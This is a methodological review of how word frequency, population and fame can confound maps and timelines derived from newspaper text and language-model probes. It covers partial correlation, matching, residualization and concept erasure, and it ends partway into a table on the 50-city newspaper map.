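# Word frequency, population and fame as confounds in maps and timelines derived from text

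## Maps and timelines from text, and how frequency can confound them

Researchers make maps and timelines from text by estimating where places lie, or when people lived, from the way names occur in writing. They may use a few years of newspapers or the internal states of a large language model. Some researchers take a successful map as evidence that a language model has learned something like a picture of the world. A recurring problem is that places and people also differ in how much is written about them. If prominence correlates with location or date, a method can seem to have recovered location or date when it has only recovered prominence.

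*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) used newspaper text to place 50 large American cities on a plane, and one axis ran loosely from east to west. In the paper's sample of the New York Times, Boston occurs 1,679 times and Seattle 304 times, although the two cities had similar populations (574,283 and 516,259). New York and Boston together have 6,265 mentions, more than all 18 western cities on the list combined (3,435). An axis that ordered cities only by how often a New York newspaper mentioned them would also tend to put Boston towards one end and Seattle towards the other, so the layout alone does not show whether the axis reflects location or frequency.

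### Vectors, probes and scores

A static word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for a word from the words that occur near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so a name with several meanings has one vector for all of them.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the method behind the newspaper layout, instead builds its vectors from a table with a row for every word and a column for every document or paragraph. Each cell holds a weighted count of the word. LSA then compresses the table, keeping the few hundred dimensions that account for most of the variation. Two cities can have similar vectors even if no paragraph names both, because their names appear with many of the same words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

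A language model processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. In the larger models, this list is several thousand numbers long. Unlike a static vector, a hidden state depends on the words that came before.

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a property from a vector or a hidden state. To probe for longitude, a researcher collects the hidden states of some thousands of place names along with the true longitudes, and finds the weights w and the constant b for which

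ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

comes closest to the truth, where the x's are the numbers in the hidden state. The researcher then applies the same weights to places that the regression has not seen.

Two scores recur. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line: it is 1 when they rise together exactly, −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear trend. R² is the share of a target's variance that a prediction accounts for:

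R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average. A probe that gives every place the average longitude scores 0, and one that does worse than that on held-out places gets a negative score. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed the Llama-2 models for the positions of tens of thousands of places. They point out that a high score shows only that the information can be decoded, and that the model may not use it.

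### Salience and its measures

Salience is how prominent a place or person is in text. Nobody can observe it directly, so studies use proxies, which include mention frequency (the number of times a name occurs in a corpus), population, Wikipedia page views, and indices of fame. Studies usually take the logarithm of mention frequency, so that an increase from 10 to 100 mentions counts as much as one from 100 to 1,000.

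These measures disagree partly because names are ambiguous. In Louwerse and Zwaan's Los Angeles Times sample, "Washington" occurs 2,404 times and "Los Angeles" only 948 times. Washington is a city, a state, a surname and shorthand for the federal government, and a raw count adds all of these together. Gurnee and Tegmark also found 31 Washington counties when cleaning their list of American places. Because of this ambiguity, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, counted country names instead of the names of individual places. A count for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would have included every use of the English adverb. Counting country names avoids most of the ambiguity but gives every town in a country the same score.

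Population and newspaper mentions are also not interchangeable measures. Las Vegas, the least populous of the 50 cities in the newspaper study, had 209 mentions in the New York Times, while El Paso, with about twice as many people, had 14. Across all 50 cities, mentions and population still correlate at .61 to .85, depending on the newspaper, though much of that is probably due to New York, which is far ahead on both.

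How closely page views track the frequency of names in text depends on which names a study includes. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with how often names appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train the OLMo language models. The correlation between the two rankings was .83 for locations and .82 for people, but these figures are inflated because the sample included only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned names of each type. Among the 200 least mentioned, the correlation was about zero for both types. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only .34 between page views and frequency in Wikipedia's text.

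Fame is even harder to measure. For historical figures, Gurnee and Tegmark used the index number of each person's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and they call this measure imperfect. A study that controls for one of these quantities therefore doesn't control for the rest, and for obscure names it may control for very little.

### When salience can explain a map

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they began to predict traits from brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) discusses predicting a person's gender. Men have about 15% more volume inside the skull on average, so a program that predicts gender well may be detecting only overall size rather than the brain's local structure. By the paper's definition, a confound is something other than what the researcher mainly wants to study that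 still correlates with the target and leaves a trace in the data. Whether a variable is a confound depends on the question. Someone who only wants accurate predictions has no reason to object if a program uses brain size or, with text, how often a name is mentioned.

Salience can explain a map or a timeline only if it correlates with the target, it can be read from the representation, and the probe uses it. The first two conditions come from their definition.

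The correlation between a name's frequency and the target, such as longitude, varies from corpus to corpus. A New York newspaper, for example, writes more about eastern cities. In an extract of The Pile, a large collection of mostly English text used to train language models, Godey and colleagues found no correlation between how often a country's name occurs and its longitude, and only a weak one with latitude (p = .06). So at the level of countries, frequency in that corpus would be of little help to a longitude probe.

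For dates, the relation may not be linear. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that language models' mean score for recognising entities was .40 for those founded between 1900 and 1950, .25 for those from before 1800 and .26 for those from 2000 onwards. If prominence has that shape, a low value fits 1750 about as well as 2010, and a probe using only prominence could not distinguish the two. The newspaper map tests this condition for places, and the death years of historical figures test it for people.

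*Readability.* The direct test, covered in a later case, is to train a regression to predict word frequency and city population from word vectors. Related evidence comes from a study of hidden states, *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained probes for one attribute of a place, then checked how well the same probes predicted its other attributes. Probes for area, population and latitude picked up one another's attributes, in some cases more strongly than the attributes are correlated in reality. For people, a probe trained on the year someone started work predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. None of these attributes is mention frequency, but the result makes it plausible that a probe fitted to latitude also picks up size.

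Whether a probe uses salience is the hardest of the three to establish. Salience can correlate with longitude and be readable from the vectors, yet a probe may give it almost no weight because the vectors contain a better predictor. Regional vocabulary may be one such predictor. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that the static vectors of places farther east lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places lie closer to the names of American universities. Country membership may be another. As Gurnee and Tegmark note, a probe could add up "is in France" and "is in Peru" features, each weighted by the country's coordinates, without the model having any map. So ruling out salience does not by itself show that the model has a map.

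It can also be hard to tell which cue is being used. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which examines how language models compare entities, warns that if popularity and co-occurrence correlate, an effect attributed to one may come from the other. Three of the later cases bear on which cues are used: maps built from texts with controlled co-occurrence, regional scores computed from cosine differences, and the coordinates of world places in Llama-2.

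A single measure of salience, such as mention frequency, gives each place one number. A linear prediction of both latitude and longitude from that number puts every place on one straight line across the map. Mention frequency could therefore order cities fairly well from east to west or from north to south, but it could not by itself spread them over two dimensions.

### Confound and moderator

The term "frequency effects" covers two different claims. One is that salience indicates where a place is, which makes it a confound. The other is that places are easier to locate when more has been written about them, which makes salience a moderator of accuracy. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between confounding and effect modification. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* (Godina, Jacob and Ganguli, 2022) illustrates confounding with age, which makes both Alzheimer's disease and brain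 atrophy more likely and so can create an apparent association between them. In effect modification, the strength of a relationship varies with the level of a third variable.

Four invented cities, in order from west to east, show the difference.

| City | True longitude | Mentions (confound) | Predicted | Mentions (moderator) | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0° | 10 | 0° | 10,000 | 1° |
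| Birch | 10° | 100 | 10° | 10 | 18° |
| Cedar | 20° | 1,000 | 20° | 10 | 12° |
| Elm | 30° | 10,000 | 30° | 10,000 | 29° |

In the confound example, mentions grow tenfold with every ten degrees of longitude. The rule "take the number of zeros in the count, subtract one, multiply by ten" gives every longitude exactly, with an R² of 1. But the rule uses only how often each city is mentioned, so it would give a fifth city in the far west with 10,000 mentions the same longitude as Elm.

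In the moderator example, the two famous cities lie at opposite ends, so the correlation between the logarithm of mentions and longitude is zero. A salience-only baseline, a linear predictor that uses only mention counts, can do no better than predicting 15° for every city, which gives an R² of 0. The probe in the table has an R² of .74. Its predictions are off by one degree for the famous cities and eight for the obscure ones, and it puts Birch and Cedar in the wrong order. The probe's information about location comes from a source other than salience, but it has more of this information for the famous cities, Alder and Elm.

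Confounds and moderators call for different checks. To check for a confound, the analyst holds salience constant and sees whether the map remains. For a moderator, the usual advice is to report accuracy separately for well-known and obscure items, since one overall figure describes neither group. Higher accuracy on famous cities is not evidence that a probe is decoding fame. Godey and colleagues found moderation in several sizes of the Pythia language models, where probe errors were smaller for places in countries whose names are more frequent in The Pile. The correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not significant. The population of the place itself made no difference, even though country populations and country-name counts correlate at .52.

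Both effects can occur together. If a corpus has more text about the north, northern places will be easier to locate, and their prominence will also be a weak hint that they are northern.

### When location causes salience

Salience is sometimes just a nuisance that happens to correlate with geography. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their data include far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. An accident like this in how data are compiled can link a region to one type of place, and so to that type's typical level of prominence. History can produce the same pattern on a larger scale, where early settlement made one coast both more populous and more written about.

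But location can also directly affect how often a newspaper mentions a place, because newspapers cover their own region more heavily. In the New York Times sample, Boston has 5.5 times as many mentions as Seattle. In the Los Angeles Times, it has about twice as many (237 against 116). Boston's lead shrinks but remains, so regional coverage probably explains part of it and Boston's general prominence another part.

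To the extent that home coverage is responsible, a city's location affects how often it is mentioned, which in turn affects its vector. Salience is then a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Controlling for a mediator when estimating a total effect is an error that epidemiologists call overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* explains that the adjustment blocks the path through the mediator and so biases the estimate of the total effect. Holding mention frequency constant in a newspaper map would discard some real geographic information, namely whatever the number of mentions indicates about a city's distance from the newsroom.

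Whether that is a loss depends on the claim. If the claim is that text contains information about location, mention counts are part of that information, and removing them understates it. If the claim is that the vectors hold the positions of cities relative to one another, distance from one newsroom is poor evidence, and an analyst has good reason to remove it. Accuracy could drop after controlling for mention counts because they correlated with location by accident, or because real geography affected how much coverage each city received. Comparing newspapers from different coasts can help separate these explanations, because the home region changes while the cities' locations stay the same.

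## What partial correlation, matching and residualization remove

An analyst can control for salience by computing partial correlations, matching places of similar salience, or subtracting salience from the data before fitting a probe (residualization). These methods don't always give the same result. Each can leave some of the effect of salience in place and also remove real geographic information.

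### Partial correlation

Take one axis of a map made from text, which gives every city a position from west to east. Write a for the correlation between map position and true longitude, b for the one between salience and longitude, and c for the one between salience and map position. The partial correlation between map and longitude, controlling for salience, is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

The formula comes from separately regressing map position (m) and longitude (y) on salience (s), with all three variables rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The regressions predict c·s for map position and b·s for longitude, which leaves the residuals m − c·s and y − b·s. The average product of these residuals is a − bc − bc + bc = a − bc, and their variances are 1 − c² and 1 − b². Dividing a − bc by the square root of (1 − c²)(1 − b²) gives the formula. So a partial correlation is an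 ordinary correlation between the parts of map position and longitude that salience doesn't predict.

Suppose that a is .75, b is .40 and c is .50. Then a − bc is .55, the square root is .79, and the partial correlation is .69, so salience accounts for little of this map's success. If c is −.20 instead, bc becomes −.08, the top of the fraction rises to .83, and the partial correlation rises to .92. In this second case, prominent cities lie farther east, but the map shifts them slightly west. Salience was making the map worse, so removing it strengthens the correlation. Statisticians call this suppression, and Snoek and colleagues note that it can also raise the accuracy of predictions from brain scans. A result that gets stronger after a control is therefore not a sign of a mistake.

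If a paper reports a and b but not c, the formula still gives a lower bound on the partial correlation, which is useful for the newspaper map.

### What a noisy measure leaves behind

A map that contains no geography can still correlate with longitude if its axis follows salience, with some random scatter, and salience happens to be higher in the east. If the axis correlates with salience at c = .80 and salience correlates with longitude at b = .60, the map correlates with longitude at .80 × .60 = .48. Controlling for salience brings this to exactly zero.

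In practice, though, an analyst controls for a measure of salience, such as mention counts. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the thing it measures. Random error multiplies each of the measure's correlations by the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of .5, b falls from .60 to .42 and c from .80 to .57, while a stays at .48. The product bc is then .24, and the partial correlation is .32. An analyst would report that two thirds of the correlation remains after controlling for salience, even though the map contains only salience and noise. Even a reliability of .8 leaves a spurious partial correlation of .16.

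Real measures of salience may be less reliable than that. Page views and frequency in Wikipedia's text correlated at only .34 in one of the comparisons above. If both measured the same underlying salience with independent errors of equal size, each would have a reliability of .34, and the spurious partial correlation would be .38.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlate at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of .40, reduces it only to .33. In 92% of 10,000 simulation runs, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for these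 ratings.

Larger samples make false positives more likely, because they make it easier to detect whatever the control failed to remove. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only .2 and a reliability of .4, the test wrongly detects an independent effect 76% of the time. Studies of place names can have samples that large, so a significant partial correlation in such a study is weak evidence of an independent effect. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the other parameters. A simpler step is to recompute the partial correlation under several assumed reliabilities and see at which one it reaches zero.

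The opposite mistake is to skip the control because salience and longitude are not significantly correlated in the sample. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes several medical papers that dismissed a confounder for this reason. In a small sample, a correlation large enough to bias the result can still be non-significant.

### Matching and stratification

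Matching changes the set of places instead of adjusting the numbers. To build a frequency-matched subset, an analyst might proceed like this:

1. Take the logarithm of each city's mention count and divide the cities into an eastern and a western half.
2. For each eastern city, look for an unused western city whose log count differs by no more than 0.1, which allows about 26% more mentions.
3. Drop every city without a partner.
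4. Check that log count and longitude no longer correlate among the cities that remain, since they may still do so within each half.
5. Fit and score a new probe on these cities.

Refitting the probe on the matched cities matters because a probe fitted to the full set may have learned to rely on salience. Its score on the matched cities would then be too low, even if the vectors contain plenty of other information about location. Analysts can also match words by frequency, as in the case on world places.

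Stratification keeps all the cities. The analyst sorts them into bands by mention count, scores the map within each band, and averages the results. The separate scores can also show whether the map's performance depends on mention count. But mention counts still vary within a band. In a band from 100 to 1,000 mentions, one city can have ten times as many as another, and narrowing the bands soon leaves too few cities in each.

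The most obvious drawback of matching is a smaller sample. To make brain size and gender uncorrelated, Snoek and colleagues had to discard 40% of their 217 participants for one type of scan and 46% for another. Accuracy then rose in many of their tests, even though they had removed a helpful cue and much of the data. They traced the increase to the selection, which tended to discard people the program would have misclassified, so matching can make accuracy look better than it is.

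The correlation after matching can also be too low, because matching may narrow the range of the target. If the matched cities have half the original standard deviation of longitude and the map's errors stay the same size, a correlation of .75 falls to .49.

Matching also changes which cities the result describes. New York is mentioned so much more than any western city in the New York Times sample that it can't be matched. The cities that remain are less famous than is typical in the East and more famous than is typical in the West. If the counts are noisy, some cities were matched only because of error. An eastern city with a surprisingly low count, for example, is probably more famous than its count suggests. Matching on a poor measure of fame therefore leaves a real difference in fame between the eastern and western cities, much as a partial correlation does.

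### Residualization

Residualization subtracts whatever a regression can predict from salience. To residualize the features, the analyst takes each number x in the vector, regresses it on log mentions s, and keeps the remainder:

x′ = x − k(s − s̄), where k = Cov(x, s) / Var(s)

The longitude probe then uses x′ in place of x. To residualize the target, the analyst does the same to longitude and leaves the vectors unchanged. Residualizing both longitude and a single map axis gives the partial correlation. In the first example above, where the partial correlation was .69, residualizing only the map gives .64 and residualizing only longitude gives .60. The phrase "regress out frequency" can refer to any of these procedures, so figures from papers that use it aren't directly comparable.

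Residualizing only the features also lowers the highest R² a probe can reach. The corrected features are uncorrelated with salience, so a linear probe cannot recover the share of longitude's variance that salience explains, b². If b is .60, a probe could reach an R² of only .64, even with perfect vectors.

Some researchers instead add the confound to the probe's inputs. Snoek and colleagues explain that this doesn't control for the confound, because a probe is judged by its overall accuracy, and another useful input can only improve that. Adding a confound does work in an ordinary regression, where it adjusts the coefficients of the other variables. The regression controls in a later case, on Twitter data, work this way.

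The regression on salience should use only the training items. Fitting it to all items forces the correlation between features and salience to be exactly zero over the whole set. If the training items then show a slight positive correlation, the held-out items must show a negative one, so the probe learns a pattern that is wrong for them. In the brain-scan study, this pushed accuracy below chance in some tests. The problem grows with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and target, so it is a serious risk for hidden states with several thousand dimensions.

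Refitting the regression on each training set and subtracting its predictions from both training and held-out items removed the bias. In the published version of the study, Snoek and colleagues conclude that this was the only method they tested that seemed to control for confounds properly. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar and famous people and places, used this method to remove the effect of name length.

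Residualization can also put information about the confound into the features. If a feature has only the values 0 and 1, and a tenth of the log mention count is subtracted from it, the count can be read from the decimals. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes how confound removal causes such leaks. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely example, in which predictions of test scores improved slightly after sex, age and education were removed. A linear probe is less exposed to the leak than a flexible model, because the residualized features have no linear relation to the count in the data used for the regression.

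### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure needs mention counts only for fitting, whereas ordinary residualization needs one for every place, including the held-out ones. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if every number in the vector has zero covariance with that concept, and derives the smallest change to the vectors that achieves this. The paper deals mainly with categories such as parts of speech, but the method extends to a continuous quantity like log mentions if predictions are scored by squared error.

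For a single quantity, the method amounts to fitting a linear probe for salience and residualizing the vectors on its predictions ŝ instead of on the true counts:

x′ = x − k(ŝ − s̄), where k = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

This removes one direction from the vectors. An older technique, iterative nullspace projection, removes one direction after another until probes can no longer predict the attribute. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, it took out 360 dimensions and still left some of that information behind, while LEACE took out 17.

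### Removing too much

When salience and location correlate, erasing salience also damages the information about location, even if the two are stored separately. For example, 80 of 100 eastern cities might be famous, but only 20 of 100 western cities. Each city's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for east or 0 for west, and the second is 1 for famous or 0 for obscure. A probe can read location perfectly from the first number and ignore the second.

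Linear erasure of fame has to make the average vector the same for famous and obscure cities. The location number violates this by itself, since its average is .8 among famous cities and .2 among obscure ones. The only combination that meets the condition is location minus .6 times fame:

| City | Value after erasing fame |
|---|---|
| Eastern, obscure | 1 |
| Eastern, famous | .4 |
| Western, obscure | 0 |
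| Western, famous | −.6 |

The R² of a linear probe for location falls from 1 to .64, although the original probe did not use fame. Fame can still be read within each region, since every eastern city with a value of .4 is famous.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for binary categories. If target and nuisance are associated, erasing the nuisance over all items must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the nuisance linearly readable among items with the same target value. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and such traces of the nuisance remained in all four image models. Their alternative removes only the differences within each target group. Applied to the 200 cities, it would delete the fame number and leave the location number intact. If the vectors had contained only fame, it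 would have left nothing for a location probe to detect. It is therefore better suited to testing a map than erasure over all items is, but its guarantee covers only the data used for fitting.

Controlling for a variable can even create an apparent map when the vectors contain none. Suppose a city's coverage depends equally on how far east it is, how many tourists it has, and chance, and that longitude and tourism are unrelated. If the vectors contain only tourism, they have no correlation with longitude. But among cities with equal coverage, those farther west tend to have more tourists, which offsets the effect of their location. Controlling for coverage therefore produces a partial correlation of −.50 between tourism and longitude, and a probe can use a negative correlation as easily as a positive one. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* warns more generally that controlling for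 a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias.

### Nonlinear traces and random removals

Residualizing vectors on log mentions makes their covariance with log mentions zero, but it removes only the linear part of the relation. For example, one of the numbers in a vector might be high only for a few dozen world-famous cities. The nonlinear part of that pattern remains after residualizing, and if those cities lie mostly in the north, a linear probe for latitude can still use it. Residualizing on the square of log mentions as well, or on a set of indicators for frequency bands, removes more of the nonlinear part.

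A nonlinear probe may recover still more after LEACE or a related method, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out. Several recent methods try to erase nonlinear information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested one on data that include gender in static word vectors, and found that the concept became harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure meant discarding more of each vector. *MANCE* (2026) tries to limit the damage by keeping the edited vectors close to ones that a model would naturally produce. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear probe without harming the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

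Any large removal may lower a probe's score, so a fall after removing salience means little until the analyst has also removed something of similar size that is unrelated to salience. Belrose and colleagues ran this kind of control when they erased parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's prediction error was .69 bits per byte of text both before any erasure and after they removed random directions, but it rose to 1.73 when they erased parts of speech with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder method. They note that they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech if they had used only the cruder method.

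Removing an equal number of random directions may not be an adequate control, because some directions carry far more variance than others. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2's hidden states everything that static vectors could predict. The control therefore removed random directions until they accounted for the same share of variance. A second control repeated the subtraction with the static vectors assigned to the wrong places, to check that the regression itself did not lower the probe's scores. The scores barely changed in either control. The same two controls would work for salience, with mention counts shuffled among the places.

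### The salience-only baseline

A salience-only baseline can use log mentions, population, page views or all three. Snoek and colleagues ran the equivalent test with brain size, which alone predicted gender with a score of about .8 (chance is .5).

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such baselines into a scale for probe scores. The floor is the best R² anyone could get from some restricted information O, and the ceiling is the best R² from the full input I:

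floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

T is the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the variance of the target that remains, on average, among items with the same O. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and a probe's normalized score U is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When salience is the restricted information, the floor is the salience-only baseline. Garg estimates the floor by fitting several linear and nonlinear regressors and scoring them on held-out items. The floor can therefore include a curved relation that a partial correlation would miss, such as one where entities from the middle of a timeline are the most prominent. For place names, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make U smaller.

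Garg's baseline for places uses spelling instead of salience. Short letter sequences in the names predict the coordinates of world places with an R² of .61, so a score of .6 from a model's hidden states would be unimpressive. For places in New York City, the spelling baseline is .33, about as high as the published Llama-2 scores of .22 to .36. Garg recommends a nested series of baselines where no single one is clearly right. For salience, the series could start with mention frequency, then add population and page views, and then spelling.

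Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks a slightly different question. It trains one probe on the baseline information and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, and reports the gain. Comparing a probe with the floor penalizes vectors for lacking salience information, while the conditional gain credits them with whatever they add to it. Garg divides this gain by the headroom to get a conditional version of U. For a single map axis, with linear regressions and a ceiling of 1, the conditional version is exactly the squared partial correlation. The invented maps from earlier show how the two scores differ:

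| Map | Probe R² | Floor | U | Conditional U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation of .69 | .56 | .16 | .48 | .48 |
| Partial correlation of .92 | .56 | .16 | .48 | .85 |
| Salience only, measured perfectly | .23 | .36 | −.20 | .00 |
| Salience only, reliability of .5 | .23 | .18 | .06 | .10 |

U does not distinguish the top two maps because it does not account for how salience relates to the map. The conditional score detects the suppression. In the bottom row, a noisy count makes the floor too low, so both scores wrongly indicate that the map contains information beyond salience. A baseline is therefore no less vulnerable to measurement error than a partial correlation.

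The headroom matters when an analyst compares datasets. In a simulation by Garg, noisier data reduced the headroom from .62 to .33 and the conditional gain from .58 to .31. The share of the headroom recovered, U, was .95 both times, so the smaller gain did not mean that the model's hidden states had got worse. But when the headroom is tiny, small differences in accuracy change U a lot. For probes that guess a chatbot user's age, the wording of the conversation already gives an accuracy of .98, so a probe at .98 gets a U of .11 and one at .96 gets −.78. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores.

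The table compares the controls as applied to salience.

| Control | Assumes | Removes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Straight-line relations and an accurate measure of salience | The linear effect of salience on map and target | Curved relations and salience hidden by measurement error |
| Matching | Enough places with similar salience in every region | Differences in measured salience between regions | Places without a match, which may be the most famous ones |
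| Stratification | Little variation in salience within each band | Differences between bands | Differences within bands |
| Residualizing the features | A linear relation, estimated on training items only | The part of each feature that salience predicts, including some real geography | Nonlinear traces |
| Residualizing the target | The same | The part of longitude or date that salience predicts | Salience in the vectors, which still adds noise |
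| LEACE | The same, with salience known only for the training items | The direction that allows a linear reading of salience | Nonlinear traces and salience within regions |
| Erasure within target groups | Known locations or dates for the training items | Salience differences among items from the same region or era | Nonlinear traces and differences on new items |
| Salience-only floor | A good measure of salience and a flexible enough regression | Nothing; it sets the score that a probe has to beat | Whether the probe uses salience |
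| Conditional probing | The same | Credit for what salience already predicts | Changes in headroom between datasets, unless the gain is normalized |

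## The map of 50 American cities from three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan did not hold mention frequency constant in the newspaper map from the opening example, but they printed the coordinates of all 50 cities and how often each one appears in each newspaper, so readers can work out much of the missing control themselves. This is worth doing because later work tends to treat the map as settled. Barenholtz, for example, cites it among well-established results.

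### How the map was made

The texts are random samples of 3.0 million words from the Wall Street Journal and 4.9 million from the New York Times (both July 1994 to December 1996), and 3.9 million from the Los Angeles Times (May 1994 to August 1996). Louwerse and Zwaan left out paragraphs of fewer than 100 words, so that each city name would have enough context. For the New York Times, LSA started from a table of 53,263 words by 35,299 paragraphs and reduced each word to 300 numbers. The cosines between all pairs of cities then formed a 50 × 50 table of similarities.

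Multidimensional scaling converts the similarities in such a table into distances, places 50 points on a plane, and moves them until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. The procedure does not use the cities' true coordinates. Two dimensions fitted the data moderately well, accounting for 62% of the variance for the Journal, 51% for the New York Times and 52% for the Los Angeles Times.

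The resulting axes have no compass directions, so the layout could be a mirror image of the real map. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes such maps as recovering only relative positions. In all three newspapers, the first axis correlated with longitude and the second with latitude.

| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
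|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | .607 | .322 | .529 |
| New York Times | .286 | .403 | .277 |
| Los Angeles Times | .324 | .437 | .427 |

The last column comes from bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and resizes one map to fit another and then measures how well the points agree. All nine correlations are statistically significant, but they differ in strength. The Journal's first axis shares 37% of its variance with longitude, while the New York Times's shares 8%.

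Small samples probably explain some of the weakness. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, repeated the analysis with more text from the same newspapers and found bidimensional correlations above .6 for all three. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because they chose settings such as the minimum document length by how well the maps matched the actual locations of the same 50 cities. They did not control for mention frequency either.

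Names made of several words are another possible source of error. In one of the three newspaper analyses (the paper doesn't specify which), "New York" has a cosine of .88 with "New Orleans" and .46 with "new car", apparently because of the shared word. Louwerse and Zwaan present this as noise that hurts the map, but a shared word can also make the map more accurate. San Diego, San Francisco and San Jose are all in California, though San Antonio is in Texas, so a method that grouped these names only because of "San" would still put three western cities together.

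### New York and the link with population

The paper's second hypothesis is that newspapers mention populous cities more often. The correlations between mentions and population are .847 for the Journal, .839 for the New York Times and .612 for the Los Angeles Times.

Much of this comes from New York, which is far ahead on both measures. Recalculating from the printed tables without it gives .45, .40 and .32. Los Angeles and Chicago account for about three quarters of the remaining covariance in the New York Times. Population is a poor guide to coverage for most of the cities. Boston, Atlanta and Miami each have fewer than 600,000 inhabitants but more mentions in the New York Times than Houston, which has 1.6 million.

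Larger cities do get more mentions in other countries. In *Language statistics as a window into mental representations*, Günther and Rinaldi (2022) counted mentions of the 40 largest cities in each of the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, using large web corpora in the local language. They took logarithms of both population and mentions, which limits the influence of a single giant city. They estimated that a city with twice the population gets about 2.3 times as many mentions.

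They also warn against reading this as a direct effect of size. People write about places that matter to them, and larger places usually matter to more people. When they compared countries, the Vatican had far more mentions than its population would predict.

### The replication on web text

Newspaper articles often begin with the city and state where the story was written, so LSA might group Memphis with Nashville only because "Tennessee" follows both names. To test this, Louwerse and Zwaan used a collection of short word sequences from a trillion words of web text. They counted how often two of the 50 cities appear together within four or five words, and applied multidimensional scaling to the counts.

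The two-dimensional fit was poor, accounting for 23% of the variance, but the axes correlated with longitude at .36 and latitude at .32. The bidimensional correlation was also .32. The map from direct co-occurrence was thus about as good as the weaker newspaper maps, though it used a corpus about 250,000 times larger.

This replication makes the newspaper format a less likely explanation, but it does little to rule out mention frequency. Two cities that are both mentioned often will appear together more often by chance. Louwerse and Zwaan rescaled raw co-occurrence counts to run from −1 to 1 but did not divide them by the frequencies of the two names. Cosine similarity at least ignores the length of the vectors.

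Recchia and Louwerse later made that division on the same web data. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two names x and y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

A city's score stays the same if its mentions and co-occurrences both become ten times as frequent. For each of the 50 cities, they found the highest-scoring of 1,283 other American places whose coordinates they supplied. They discarded outliers and averaged the positions of the rest. The bidimensional correlation with the true map was between .78 and .91, depending on how many high-scoring places they used.

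This method calculates a city's position from the coordinates of its neighbours, so fame alone can't move a city east. The result is therefore good evidence that co-occurrence contains geographic information beyond frequency. But much of the result depends on the supplied coordinates, and it can't be used to determine how much of the original newspaper map reflects frequency. The next case covers experiments that control co-occurrence directly and so come closer to isolating its effect.

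### Accuracy for rare and frequent names

Louwerse and Zwaan examined frequency by dividing the cities into groups with low, medium and high mention counts and computing a bidimensional correlation for each group. This tests whether frequency moderates accuracy, but not whether it is a confound.

Groups this small can produce high correlations by chance, because bidimensional regression is free to rotate and resize the map until it fits. For two unrelated sets of n points, scattered normally and equally in both directions, the correlation exceeds

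√(1 − .05^(1/(n − 2)))

only 5% of the time. The average chance correlation is about .13 for 48 cities but .46 for five. The first of these figures matches a simulation by Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, who paired coordinates at random 1,000 times for 48 Chinese cities and got an average of .13. The last two columns of the table are calculated on this basis, and the other figures are from the paper.

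| Newspaper | Mentions | Cities | Correlation | Chance average | 5% threshold |
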